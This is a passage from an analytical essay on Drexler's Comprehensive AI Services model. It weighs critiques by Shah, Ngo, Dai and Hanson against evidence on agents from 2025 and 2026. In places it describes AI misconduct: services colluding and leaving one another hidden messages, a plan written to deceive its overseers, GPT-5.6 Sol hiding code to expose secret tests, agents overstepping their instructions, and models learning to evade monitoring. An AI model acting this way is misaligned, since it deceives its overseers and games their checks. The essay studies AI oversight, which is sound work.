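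| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Beam | Arch | Cable |
| Lifespan | Arch | Cable | Beam |
| Appearance | Cable | Beam | Arch |

Each ranking is consistent. But if the services vote on two designs at a time, beam beats arch with votes from the cost and appearance services, arch beats cable with votes from cost and lifespan, and cable beats beam with votes from lifespan and appearance. A utility function for the group would have to give beam a higher number than arch, arch a higher one than cable, and cable a higher one than beam. Beam's number would then be higher than itself, so no such function exists.

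This result applies to utility functions over the three designs. If the function can also depend on the whole history of votes, the group maximises utility in the same trivial sense as the twitching creature. In either case, the group has no stable preference about bridges that would let us predict what it will build.

Drexler considers disagreement between services useful because a client can have one service criticise another and give the critic information that the other doesn't receive. Treating the two as one entity would hide that option.

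But someone has to choose the order of the votes, and in this example the order determines the winner. If beam and arch compete first, beam wins and then loses to cable. Starting with arch and cable leads to beam, and starting with cable and beam leads to arch. A coordinator that knew the rankings could get any bridge it wanted without changing any votes. The group's decisions would then serve the coordinator's goal, even though the group had no goal of its own.

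### Groups that act without a common goal

A group without a utility function can still act much like a single agent, as companies do. Directors can vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A, departments fight over budgets, and managers want different things from shareholders. Yet the same company can pursue profit for decades, buy up its rivals and lobby against laws that would restrain it. Its contracts, bonuses and need for money keep many people working toward roughly the same ends, even if none of them cares about the company's long-term success. A collection of AI services could have similar arrangements.

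Drexler recognises that something like instrumental subgoals would appear in an economy of services. He calls them tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. For example, software that works well and causes no trouble stays in use, which resembles self-preservation. Security services protect other programs from tampering. Competition improves technology, and services gain resources by selling something of value, or by theft and fraud. None of this requires an agent that plans for the whole system. In his view, attributing it to a superintelligent will would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem or the global economy.

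The difference matters for control because an economy doesn't work out how to deceive a particular regulator. But companies sometimes do, even though they also consist of parts with limited jobs. Drexler's argument shows that capable services don't automatically acquire a common purpose when they are combined, but it doesn't rule out incentives giving them one. Even without a plan, a system can harm people through an unplanned tendency.

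### Agency that nobody planned

Services could also secretly work together against their users. Drexler thinks such collusion would be fragile when many systems have to take part, when any one critic can expose it, and when the systems have different tasks and information and keep no memory between questions. He expects engineers to prefer such designs anyway, because independent critics improve the answers. His argument concerns systems that answer questions. OpenAI's agents worked on longer tasks and found a way to leave one another messages, so having many agents did not by itself prevent them from communicating. Services that are copies of one model would also be less diverse than his argument assumes.

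Agent-like behaviour might also emerge without collusion. No clear line separates services from agents, and Drexler sees none between rational planning and reactions shaped by blind evolution. Evolution also produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He therefore thinks coupled services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and calls for research on how to avoid it. He recommends studying agents as well as designing safer services, because engineers need to know what they are trying to prevent.

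He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, so researchers will have long experience with such failures by the time services become very powerful. That would be much better than meeting a superintelligent agent without warning. But people can learn only from failures they see, and Shah's patient planner would not produce any until it was ready.

Ngo argues that CAIS needs each service to perform a specific, known task, and uses the human brain to show why. The brain's lobes are specialised too, and together they make up an agent. If any part that did some useful computation counted as a service, every lobe would be a service, and the combination would still be dangerous in all the usual ways. Calling the parts services therefore doesn't show that the whole is safe. The safety has to come from people knowing what each part does and what passes between the parts.

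This is hardest for the coordinator, which would need a broad understanding of the world to combine other services for unfamiliar tasks. It might also have to follow a complex plan from start to finish, so Ngo doubts that training would make it naturally short-sighted, the way it makes a translator. If the coordinator acquired goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator itself out of bounded services. Their disagreement would then be about whether such a design could compete with a more unified one.

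## Could someone connect the services into an agent?

When Ngo worries about the coordinator, he assumes that its developers are at least trying to keep it within bounds. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, asked in 2019 what would happen if someone wasn't trying. Once good services exist for planning and for carrying out plans, a person could connect them, give them internet access and have something very like the agent that Drexler's model makes unnecessary. Dai put this to Shah, who had summarised Drexler's report and defended parts of it, and Shah changed his answer during the exchange.

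### A planner, an executor and an internet connection

Drexler gives one reason to think that connecting services would not be enough. He writes that AGI "calls for conceptual breakthroughs", whereas comprehensive services grow out of ordinary research. Dai couldn't see what the breakthrough would be needed for. If services already have all the necessary abilities, joining them might be a routine programming job.

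Shah suggested that the services lacked the ability to plan over very long periods. The training methods of the time produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and it was unclear how to make them produce anything else. He argued that connecting bounded services wouldn't create long-term planning either. For example, a plan maker thinks for an hour and writes a plan for some task, and a plan executor takes the unfinished plan and carries out the next step. Each does a small job and stops, so each is a service by Drexler's definition. Together they could take on almost any task, but Shah claimed that the pair would have no instrumental subgoals.

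Dai replied with the example of a plan maker asked for a way to cure cancer. It has an hour, and its job ends when it delivers the plan, but the time limit doesn't restrict what the plan contains. A cure might take years of laboratory work, a lot of money and computing power, and the consent of regulators. A good plan will include steps for getting all of these, and perhaps for making sure that nobody cancels the programme halfway. In Dai's worst case, the plan would end cancer through human extinction and is written to deceive the people who might otherwise stop it.

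This can be dangerous even if the executor has no long-term goals. The plan extends years ahead, but each run of the executor carries out only one step, such as step 40, and then stops. The next run does the same with step 41.

Shah agreed that he had said the wrong thing. The subgoals would exist, but in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He thought this made the problem different in kind and easier to deal with, though he admitted he couldn't really say why.

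### Inspecting the plan

The clearest advantage Shah could point to in pairing a planner with an executor is that people can read the plan. He took Drexler's "AGI agent" to mean a system trained as a whole to pursue one long-term goal. Its plans would be hidden in its internal computations, and it would resist any attempt to change the goal. A planner instead gives the executor a written plan, which a person can reject and a model that predicts human approval can check for steps people would object to. The pair also has no permanent goal, because its goal depends on what someone asks for.

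Dai had already suggested that someone who wants a working agent as fast as possible could strip out whatever makes the plans readable to people and train the planner to write directly for the executor. The safeguard therefore works only if builders choose to keep it. Shah answered that if inspection is easy enough, it becomes standard practice and a builder gains little by removing it. But he accepted that Drexler's arguments on this point were not strong enough to settle the matter.

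Inspection is easier for some jobs than for others. Suppose a plan has 2,000 steps and a careful reader needs three minutes for each. Reading the plan takes 100 hours, which adds very little to the cost of a cancer programme. If the system rewrites the whole plan every week, inspecting it takes two or three full-time readers, which is still affordable. A system that trades shares and replans every minute leaves no time for a human to read its plans, so another program has to inspect them.

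Someone reviewing a plan could also approve every step without noticing their combined effect. An earlier essay, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a powerful planning tool could find is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A good plan makes the most of the client's resources, and the AI is the most useful of them. The plan might not propose this openly, but instead list sensible measures that lead the client to consult the tool about everything and always take its advice.

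One reader of the essay objected that a tool does a limited job and then stops, as a map program does when it gives you a route to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan can still turn the tool into an agent. Both are right about their own examples, because the map program can only propose routes, while Dai's plan maker can propose anything that someone could write down. Restricting a tool's possible answers therefore protects better than restricting how long it runs, but it also rules out the open-ended requests that make a general planner useful.

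Both the essay and the reply rely on a toy example, and the essay's defender conceded that working out how far it applies to realistic systems would be a much longer project.

### A coordinator made of parts

Ngo describes a similar system, a coordinator he calls an overseer, which could arise without anyone being reckless. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he adds that the overseer would probably need arbitrarily long episodes.

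In reinforcement learning, an episode is the period over which training adds up the rewards. A system trained in ten-minute episodes gets no reward for preparing for the eleventh minute. An overseer that has to launch a three-year drug trial, watch it and correct it might need three-year episodes, at least in simulation. Training would then reward the overseer for anything it does in the first month that increases its reward in the thirtieth, which could include holding on to money, computers and its own position.

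He summarizes his objection to CAIS as a dilemma. Making each service more powerful makes it harder to ensure that the service is safe by itself, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Drexler would probably answer that developers could build the overseer from bounded services. Separate services would split up the task, assign the pieces, check the results and decide when to change the plan. None of them would have to learn over three-year episodes. For example, developers could train the checking service on thousands of finished laboratory reports and reward it only for spotting errors, regardless of how the trial later turned out.

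Dividing the overseer would remove much of the training pressure behind Ngo's worry, but the system would still need a plan. Some file has to hold the overall objective and a record of progress, and each part has to read it before acting. The divided overseer is then Dai's planner and executor with more components. Even if no component has a long-term goal, the whole can work towards one for three years. Its safety again depends on someone reading what passes between the parts. It might also perform worse than an overseer trained as a whole, which would tempt developers to merge the parts again.

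### What Drexler grants

Drexler expects people to build AGI agents unless someone prevents it. He grants that AI services would make this easier, because anything that can develop AI at a superintelligent level can presumably develop an AGI agent too. He accepts that such agents could threaten human existence without proper direction or constraints. He also thinks it possible or even likely that people will build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and he considers the problems they raise particularly difficult.

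Drexler also concedes that a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the rest and presents them to the user through a single seamless interface. This service would behave much like the obedient AGI agent people had imagined, and a user might be unable to tell which of the two they were using.

When Drexler claims that AGI agents "offer no compelling value", he means value beyond what services would provide. People want AI to drive cars, design spacecraft and prove theorems. If services already do all this, an AGI agent has little to add. Drexler argues that neither economic nor military competition in itself requires one.

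But whether people build something depends on its cost as well as its value, and Drexler expects both to fall. Suppose that without advanced services, an AGI agent would be worth a billion dollars to its owner but cost ten billion to develop, so nobody builds it. Services then reduce the value it adds beyond theirs to $100,000 and its development cost to $10,000. The agent is now worth building, even though its value has fallen by a factor of ten thousand. These numbers are invented, but Drexler offers no reason to expect the value to fall faster than the cost.

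Dai also pointed out that the argument leaves out anyone who wants an agent in the hope of taking over the world before others have prepared defences. Good services for every ordinary purpose wouldn't satisfy that person. Shah replied, giving what he took to be Drexler's view, that the agent wouldn't be far enough ahead of everyone else's services to succeed. Even if that's right, someone who misjudged the odds might still try.

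Drexler can still claim, more narrowly, that an ordinary client doesn't need a self-directed, self-modifying system to get work done. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks usefulness alone makes AGI agents inevitable, but it gives little assurance that nobody will build one. His model includes some agents as products, so customers who pay for general-purpose agents don't prove him wrong as long as those agents work on tasks that a client sets.

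### Language models in loops

In the spring of 2023, programmers built something close to Shah's example, and connecting the parts required no conceptual breakthrough. Auto-GPT, a free program, ran OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in a loop. The model broke a user's goal into steps, carried one out by searching the web or writing a file, read the result and chose what to do next. Another program, BabyAGI, sent a model separate requests to do a task, add new tasks and put the list in order. Its first public version had little more than a hundred lines of code.

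Within weeks, someone acted as Dai's reckless user and gave a version of Auto-GPT, named ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile messages on Twitter. These early programs often repeated themselves or lost track of what they were doing, so the model's weakness protected people in the absence of inspection. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the organization's first evaluation of models' autonomous abilities, which covered GPT-4 and Claude, to March of the same year.

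The agents of 2025 and 2026 use the same kind of loop with much better models. METR usually measures them by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, which it calls the time horizon. Three of the figures below come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and its separate reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last figure comes from a report in The Information, as cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

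| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success (95% range where available) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes (1¼ to 6 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours if cheating counts as failure (5 to 40 hours) |
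| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The ranges are wide because METR's older task set contained few long tasks, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours on that set unreliable. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

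Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the progress in the table is above 30 minutes, which makes it more impressive.

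A horizon of a week is still far shorter than a plan that runs for years. Suppose a job consists of five tasks in a row, each at the limit of what a model can do, so that it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. It then has about a 3% chance of finishing the job. If another service can tell whether each task has succeeded and allows up to three attempts, the chance of success rises to 87.5% per task and 51% for the job, provided that the attempts are independent.

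In practice the attempts aren't independent. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed ones, three attempts give it only a 62.5% chance of success per task, and just under 10% for the job. Connecting a checker to the model helps, but not with steps the model can't do.

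Checking is also hardest for the kind of work a plan to cure cancer involves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody knows for years whether the choice was good.

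Shah was therefore partly right in 2019 that long-term planning would be the hard part. He was also right about where it might come from. The only route he found plausible was powerful reinforcement learning in a complex environment where only a long-term planner does well. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning for some of their models' main strengths, so the agents are more than older services connected together. But someone building an agent no longer has to do that training, because anyone can rent a model that already plans and acts for hours, then write the code that runs it in a loop.

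### How long they run, and who is watching

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish much faster than a person would. OpenAI reports actual running times on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which agents operate a computer. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The better agent ran for less time, so running time is a poor measure of ability.

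Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a measure of how much freedom people allow Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped or a user interrupted it was about 45 seconds. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to about 45 minutes in early January 2026. The longest stretches began to shorten somewhat in mid-January, perhaps because many new users had arrived. By then, Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person five hours, so people were giving the agent less freedom than it could have used.

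The same data give some reason to doubt Shah's hope that inspection would become standard practice. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve every action, which takes a click. New users turn this requirement off in about 20% of their sessions, and users who have had 750 sessions turn it off in more than 40%.

Experienced users still watched the agent, though, and interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on the hardest tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It made 35% of its stops to offer a choice between approaches, which is close to Shah's picture of a person reading the plan before it runs. On Anthropic's wider service for developers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step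 becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Most of this was programming, where a user can usually undo a mistake. Claude also did the classifying, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers did with the agents. The figures still suggest that people supervise agents as they work instead of inspecting in advance. In Dai's example that would be worse, because the deceptive step might come early and look harmless.

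Dai expected plans for ordinary goals to contain means that nobody had asked for, and METR (2026) saw this on a small scale when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In some runs, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Counting the cheating as failure gives the 11-hour horizon in the table, and counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. METR trusts neither number. A client who looked only at the results would have thought the agent far more capable than a client who also read how it got them.

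OpenAI has reported agents overstepping their instructions outside such tests. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) covered six reports the company published in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described further cases in October that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but took months to discover or disclose them. These incidents don't show how often agents overstep, because the number of runs that went well is missing. They do show that a company with strong reasons to watch its agents closely could not always prevent such behaviour.

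METR took some comfort from the incidents OpenAI had shared with it by June, because monitoring had caught them and the misbehaviour was fairly overt. METR would worry more if future models showed much less of this misbehaviour, because they might have become safer or might have learned in training to avoid detection. An outside evaluator would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell which.

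## Would one integrated system outperform many specialised services?

A person can read the plan a planner passes to an executor only while the two are separate. If a system trained as a whole does the same work better or more cheaply, developers have a reason to merge the parts, and Drexler's services may be only a stage in AI development. Shah and Ngo both expect this. Drexler thinks specialised systems perform better.

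### Division of labour

Drexler notes that human organisations can already do things no individual can. A company that runs a chemical plant needs expertise in organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations. Different people can learn these subjects at the same time, because a chemist needs little of what an accountant knows. The manager who coordinates them needs to know only a little of each subject. Drexler argues that a single machine doing all these jobs would have the same divisions inside it, but nobody could see them.

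People specialise partly because they learn slowly, and a machine may not share that limit. In an email to Shah, Drexler attributed specialisation to the tasks themselves, arguing that organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct links, whoever studies them. Shah suspected that these subjects only look unconnected to minds as limited as ours, but he didn't know how to argue the point further. A reader of the exchange suggested connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, then training them to see how strong the connections become.

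Separate parts can also serve many purposes. A driving system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball into the street, but children often chase balls on playgrounds. A separate model of human behaviour could learn from both places, and any service that deals with people could use it, including the driving system.

Drexler also saw specialisation arise without anyone planning it. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning. This is good evidence that dividing labour helps, but weaker evidence for services. No engineer gave the small networks their roles and the whole system learned together, so it was an integrated system by the definitions used here.

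Drexler's most confident argument, which questioned whether end-to-end training even made sense for a broad system, has aged worst. End-to-end training adjusts a whole system according to its final results, without separately designed stages. Drexler asked what the inputs would be, and what would count as a good score, for a system that had to converse, drive and do AI research. Work on language models has since provided much of the answer. Developers express very different tasks as text, train one network to predict that text, and then reward the network for good results on many kinds of work.

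### How a request finds its service

With millions of services, there has to be a way to find the right one for a task. Drexler proposes a "task space", in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. The idea builds on embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent words, pictures or products. Real embeddings can have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show how the matching works.

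1. A network gives each service a position. Suppose the three numbers stand for text, images and medicine. An X-ray reader might sit at (0, 0.8, 0.6), a medical translator at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and a photo sorter at (0, 1, 0).
2. The same network gives each request a position. Its training places requests near the services that handle them well. A request to find fractures in a scan might land at (0, 0.6, 0.8).
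3. The system compares positions by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The request scores 0.96 with the X-ray reader, 0.6 with the photo sorter and 0.48 with the translator, so it goes to the X-ray reader.
4. If no service scores well, the request has fallen into a gap between tiles. It passes to a second layer of services, which build new ones by adapting methods that have worked on similar tasks. They cover wider regions, but they are slower and need data and computing power.
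5. If that fails too, the request reaches AI research services, which search more broadly for suitable network designs, training methods and data. What they build fills the gap for later requests.

The third step was already practical when Drexler wrote. A search method of the time could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million positions in milliseconds, and the online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

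With such a system, no single service has to be very broad, because a missing skill only causes a delay. But finding a service is easier than dividing up a job. A request to cure cancer doesn't lie near any one tile, and its position in the task space doesn't show which experiments to run first or what to do when one fails. Drexler gives that work to higher-level services that delegate to narrower ones. These services could use the task space to choose helpers, but they would still have to plan the work themselves.

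### The case for merging the parts

Shah drew the opposite lesson from the history of machine learning. Engineers used to build vision systems from hand-designed stages, until networks trained end to end did better. Language processing went the same way, and in 2019 robotics seemed to be following. He concluded that for any particular task, with enough data, computing power and model size, an integrated system will outperform a structured collection of services. He limited this claim to performance on the task, and agreed with Drexler that structured systems cope better with situations unlike those in their training.

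Two years later, Shah put this as a prediction about timing. For each task, an integrated system outperforms a structured one above some level of data, computing power and model size, and that level is higher for harder tasks. Suppose, in invented units, that the level is 10 for summarising a report, 100 for writing a program and 10,000 for running a research project. When developers have 50 units, they use integrated systems for summaries and structured ones for programs. At 1,000 units, they use integrated systems for programs as well, and are assembling structured systems for research projects that nobody could automate before.

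On this view, specialised services do the hardest tasks AI can handle at any given time, but each service is soon replaced. Shah expects this pattern to hold until AI is somewhat past human level and makes no prediction after that.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo questions whether work like writing his critique could be divided among services. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much of his background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote the essay.

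He accepts that a capable system will have parts, but objects to requiring that people specify the parts' roles and connections, or even understand them, because people don't know what the best internal structure looks like. Humans also use mostly the same faculties for very different tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it takes fewer resources to build these once, in a single system, and fewer still if the system picks up new tasks quickly without retraining.

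This explains his dilemma that strong services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine. If combining weak services took almost no effort, developers could avoid the dilemma by keeping every service weak. The effort required therefore matters a great deal, and researchers can measure it.

### Make or buy

Economists have long studied a similar question about companies. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, distinguishes two ways AI could be "lumpy". Innovation is lumpy if a single advance can put one small team far ahead of everyone else, which he had long thought unlikely. Tasks are lumpy if dividing them among separate suppliers wastes a lot of effort. He reads Drexler as arguing that tasks aren't very lumpy, and Shah and Ngo as replying that efficiency will create large lumps.

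A company faces this choice when it decides whether to make something or buy it. It does better to make things that need close coordination with its central decisions or are hard to describe in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson says most scholars now reject Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. He thinks people who worry about AI make the same mistake when they imagine one vast system with little internal structure. He notes that even the best learning systems of 2019 had a lot of structure, and that larger ones would need more.

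Ngo could accept that last point, since his integrated system also has internal structure. The analogy with firms has another weakness, because two programs can become a single network, while the employees of merged companies still have separate brains and have to hold meetings. Hanson's rule still suggests that integration should work better where the steps depend closely on one another, and separate services where a short message is enough to hand work over.

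### Teams against single agents

Since 2025, researchers have compared single AI agents with teams of agents on the same tasks. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a lead agent that breaks up a question, gives the parts to other agents and combines what they find. A team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Sonnet 4 in the other roles, scored 90.2% higher on an internal research test than Opus 4 alone. Willison (2025), a programmer who had doubted that such teams were worth the trouble, quotes this result as one that helped change his mind. When asked to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found the answers by searching in parallel, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

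The team also used nearly four times as many tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, as the single agent it beat. The team used about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, and the single agent about four times as many. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a web-browsing test. Much of the team's lead may therefore have come from extra computation, which a single agent could also have used. Anthropic advised against teams for work in which all the agents need the same information or depend on one another, such as most programming.

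Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed much of this advantage by giving teams and single agents equal budgets. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: one whose members worked separately, one with a coordinator, one whose members debated each other, and one that combined a coordinator with debate.

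| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team, from worst design to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | -35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 34% | -19% to +2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | -11% to +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | -15% to -2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | -70% to -39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score and averaged -0.3% across all tasks and designs. Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations, but crafting does not. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs were barely necessary, and then used its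 budget on messages.

Extra agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. That supports Shah's view, since a single agent will pass that threshold on more kinds of work as models improve. But a low single-agent score didn't guarantee that a team would help, as the web research and command-line results show. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks each.

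### The price of a handoff

A mathematical argument explains why teams lose when everything else is equal. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare an agent that has all the available information, C, with a team that works from messages, M, which its members produce from C. If Y is the right answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that makes perfect use of C will therefore do at least as well as any team that relies on M.

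Tran and Kiela tested models on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving each system the same limit on thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and a team that passed its work along step by step averaged 37.6%. The gap is small, but the team was more complex and did no better. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better as a team on one set of questions. Tran and Kiela warn that such gains can be misleading, because a single Gemini call tends to show much less thinking than its limit allows.

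Real models make more mistakes as their context gets longer. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate when it is worth switching to a fresh agent. In their example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Its instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400 more to its context. Its risk of error rises from about 1% at the first transaction to 5% at the 22nd and 19% at the hundredth. A fresh agent starts near 1% again, but it relies on a 300-token summary from the previous agent, and each handoff adds a risk of about 2%.

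The job succeeds only if every step does. With these illustrative figures, their formula gives the following chances of success:

| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

If errors didn't increase with the length of the text, the single agent would perform better at every length because it would avoid the overhead of handoffs.

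Anchan and Sen then measured both effects on a real ledger task and predicted that dividing the work would become the better approach at about 10 transactions. They ran jobs of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and the divided system did better each time. They tested only one task and one model, and ran no jobs near the predicted crossover.

Anchan and Sen describe an extreme case in which Meyerson and colleagues divided a Towers of Hanoi puzzle into a million single moves, had several agents vote on each, and finished without an error. No single agent comes close to that result. This is the purest form of Drexler's idea, in which weak, narrow services together do what none could do alone. But the problem was unusually convenient, since the rules and the places to divide it were known in advance.

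On other tasks, running one agent repeatedly often does as well as dividing roles among several. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) compared a team of planner, executor and critic with a single agent. With equal computation, the team led by 1.5 percentage points, well within chance, and with two to three times the computation it only tied. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, had three agents check credit memos against two requirements each. On the three models that missed some defects when working alone, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects that carried an explanation. But running one agent three times and keeping everything it flagged on any run gave a better balance between missed defects and false alarms.

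These results support half of Ngo's dilemma, because combining agents adds cost and often brings no gain. They give less support to his claim that structures designed by people will be uncompetitive. Jwalapuram and colleagues, whose results Anchan and Sen also report, tested six systems that design teams of agents automatically. Asking one agent several times and comparing its answers beat them in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on one task that required a lot of reading, a division of labour designed by human experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

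The ledger calculation also fits Shah's prediction. A model that handles long texts better can get further through a task before switching to a fresh agent helps, so integrated systems would take over jobs of today's length while developers divide up longer ones. But the experiments don't follow the same tasks over several years, so they can't yet show this replacement.

### Narrow tools

Almost all the agents in these experiments are general-purpose models with different instructions, so the experiments test whether dividing work helps, but not whether a group of specialists could beat a generalist. Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models. Under a coordinator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Kim and colleagues suggest studying models trained for particular fields in future work.

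Specialised systems have clear advantages for some tasks. Stockfish, a chess engine that runs on a phone, plays far better than any human, and a general model that needs the best move would do well to use it. A language model can multiply two twenty-digit numbers by working through the digits, but a line of ordinary code does it faster, with less computation and without mistakes. Drexler expected neural networks to use conventional software much as people do.

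When a general model and a specialised one do repetitive work equally well, cost can decide between them. Suppose a general model sorts a customer's letter for 1 cent, and a small specialised model does it for a hundredth of a cent but costs $20,000 to build. The specialised model pays for itself after about two million letters, so it may make sense for a bank but not for a small charity. The break-even number rises if general models get cheaper and falls if development gets cheaper. Drexler expects AI to make development very cheap, which would leave room for many specialised models even if general models can do everything.

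### Integration and open-ended goals

Both sides often wrote as if an integrated system were the same thing as a dangerous agent. Shah came to think that his own phrase "monolithic AGI agent" had mixed up two questions. One is whether a system has separate parts that people can understand. The other is whether it pursues a long-term, open-ended goal. The answers can combine in four ways:

| | Bounded task | Open-ended goal |
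|---|---|---|
| **Separate services** | A planner and an executor that organise one conference | The same pair with instructions to make as much money as possible, indefinitely |
| **Integrated system** | A translator trained end to end | Drexler's AGI agent |

Shah disagreed with Drexler mainly about integration. He wasn't sure they disagreed much about goals, since he too thought that even integrated systems might well keep to bounded tasks.

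If integrated systems outperform specialised ones, Drexler's forecast of separate services is wrong, but AI progress still doesn't have to produce a system with open-ended goals. Ngo connects the two more closely. He thinks a system with broad faculties that learns new tasks quickly is the kind of AGI that people worry about, rather than a service. Such a system could pursue an open-ended goal more effectively than a specialised service could, but whether it has such a goal depends on how developers train it and what they ask it to do.

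Integration can weaken Drexler's safeguards even when every task stays bounded. One participant in the 2019 discussion imagined a language service that supplies a text classifier, a keyboard corrector and a translator. Each sends its errors back, and the language service adjusts its output to suit all three. All of the services improve, and each still stops when it finishes its text. But Shah expected the signals between them to become more specialised and harder for people to read. Engineers would then find it harder to tell what information a service lacks or to notice when one is doing something malicious.

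## Is one general model playing many roles still a set of services?

Drexler's report appeared just before OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large language model. The report described many separately developed systems, each for a task such as translation, driving or circuit design. As of 2026, a few companies supply a few general models, and the same model may translate a contract for one customer and fix software for the next.

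Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He thought language models still fitted his account, because a system can provide a service whatever else it can do. General ability even makes narrow roles easier to fill, since a company can turn a general model into a medical adviser with some instructions and a little extra training. But he conceded that one network could hold very broad abilities, which weakened his argument that an AGI agent would be much more complex to build than services. General agents might also be easier to develop than he had thought. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that he'd had no idea how strong and general language models could become.

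Drexler is right, by his own definition, that one model playing many roles still provides a set of services, just as a village shop that doubles as the post office provides two. But separate systems also had a safety purpose in the 2019 report, because engineers could limit what each one was able to do and use one to check another. A translator that cannot plan a coup is safe because it lacks the ability, while a model that could plan one but has instructions to translate is safe only if it follows them.

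### Four candidates for "the agent"

If a general model has brought back the single agent, it should be possible to point to it. There are four candidates.

| Unit | Lasting memory | Goal beyond the task | Single point of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
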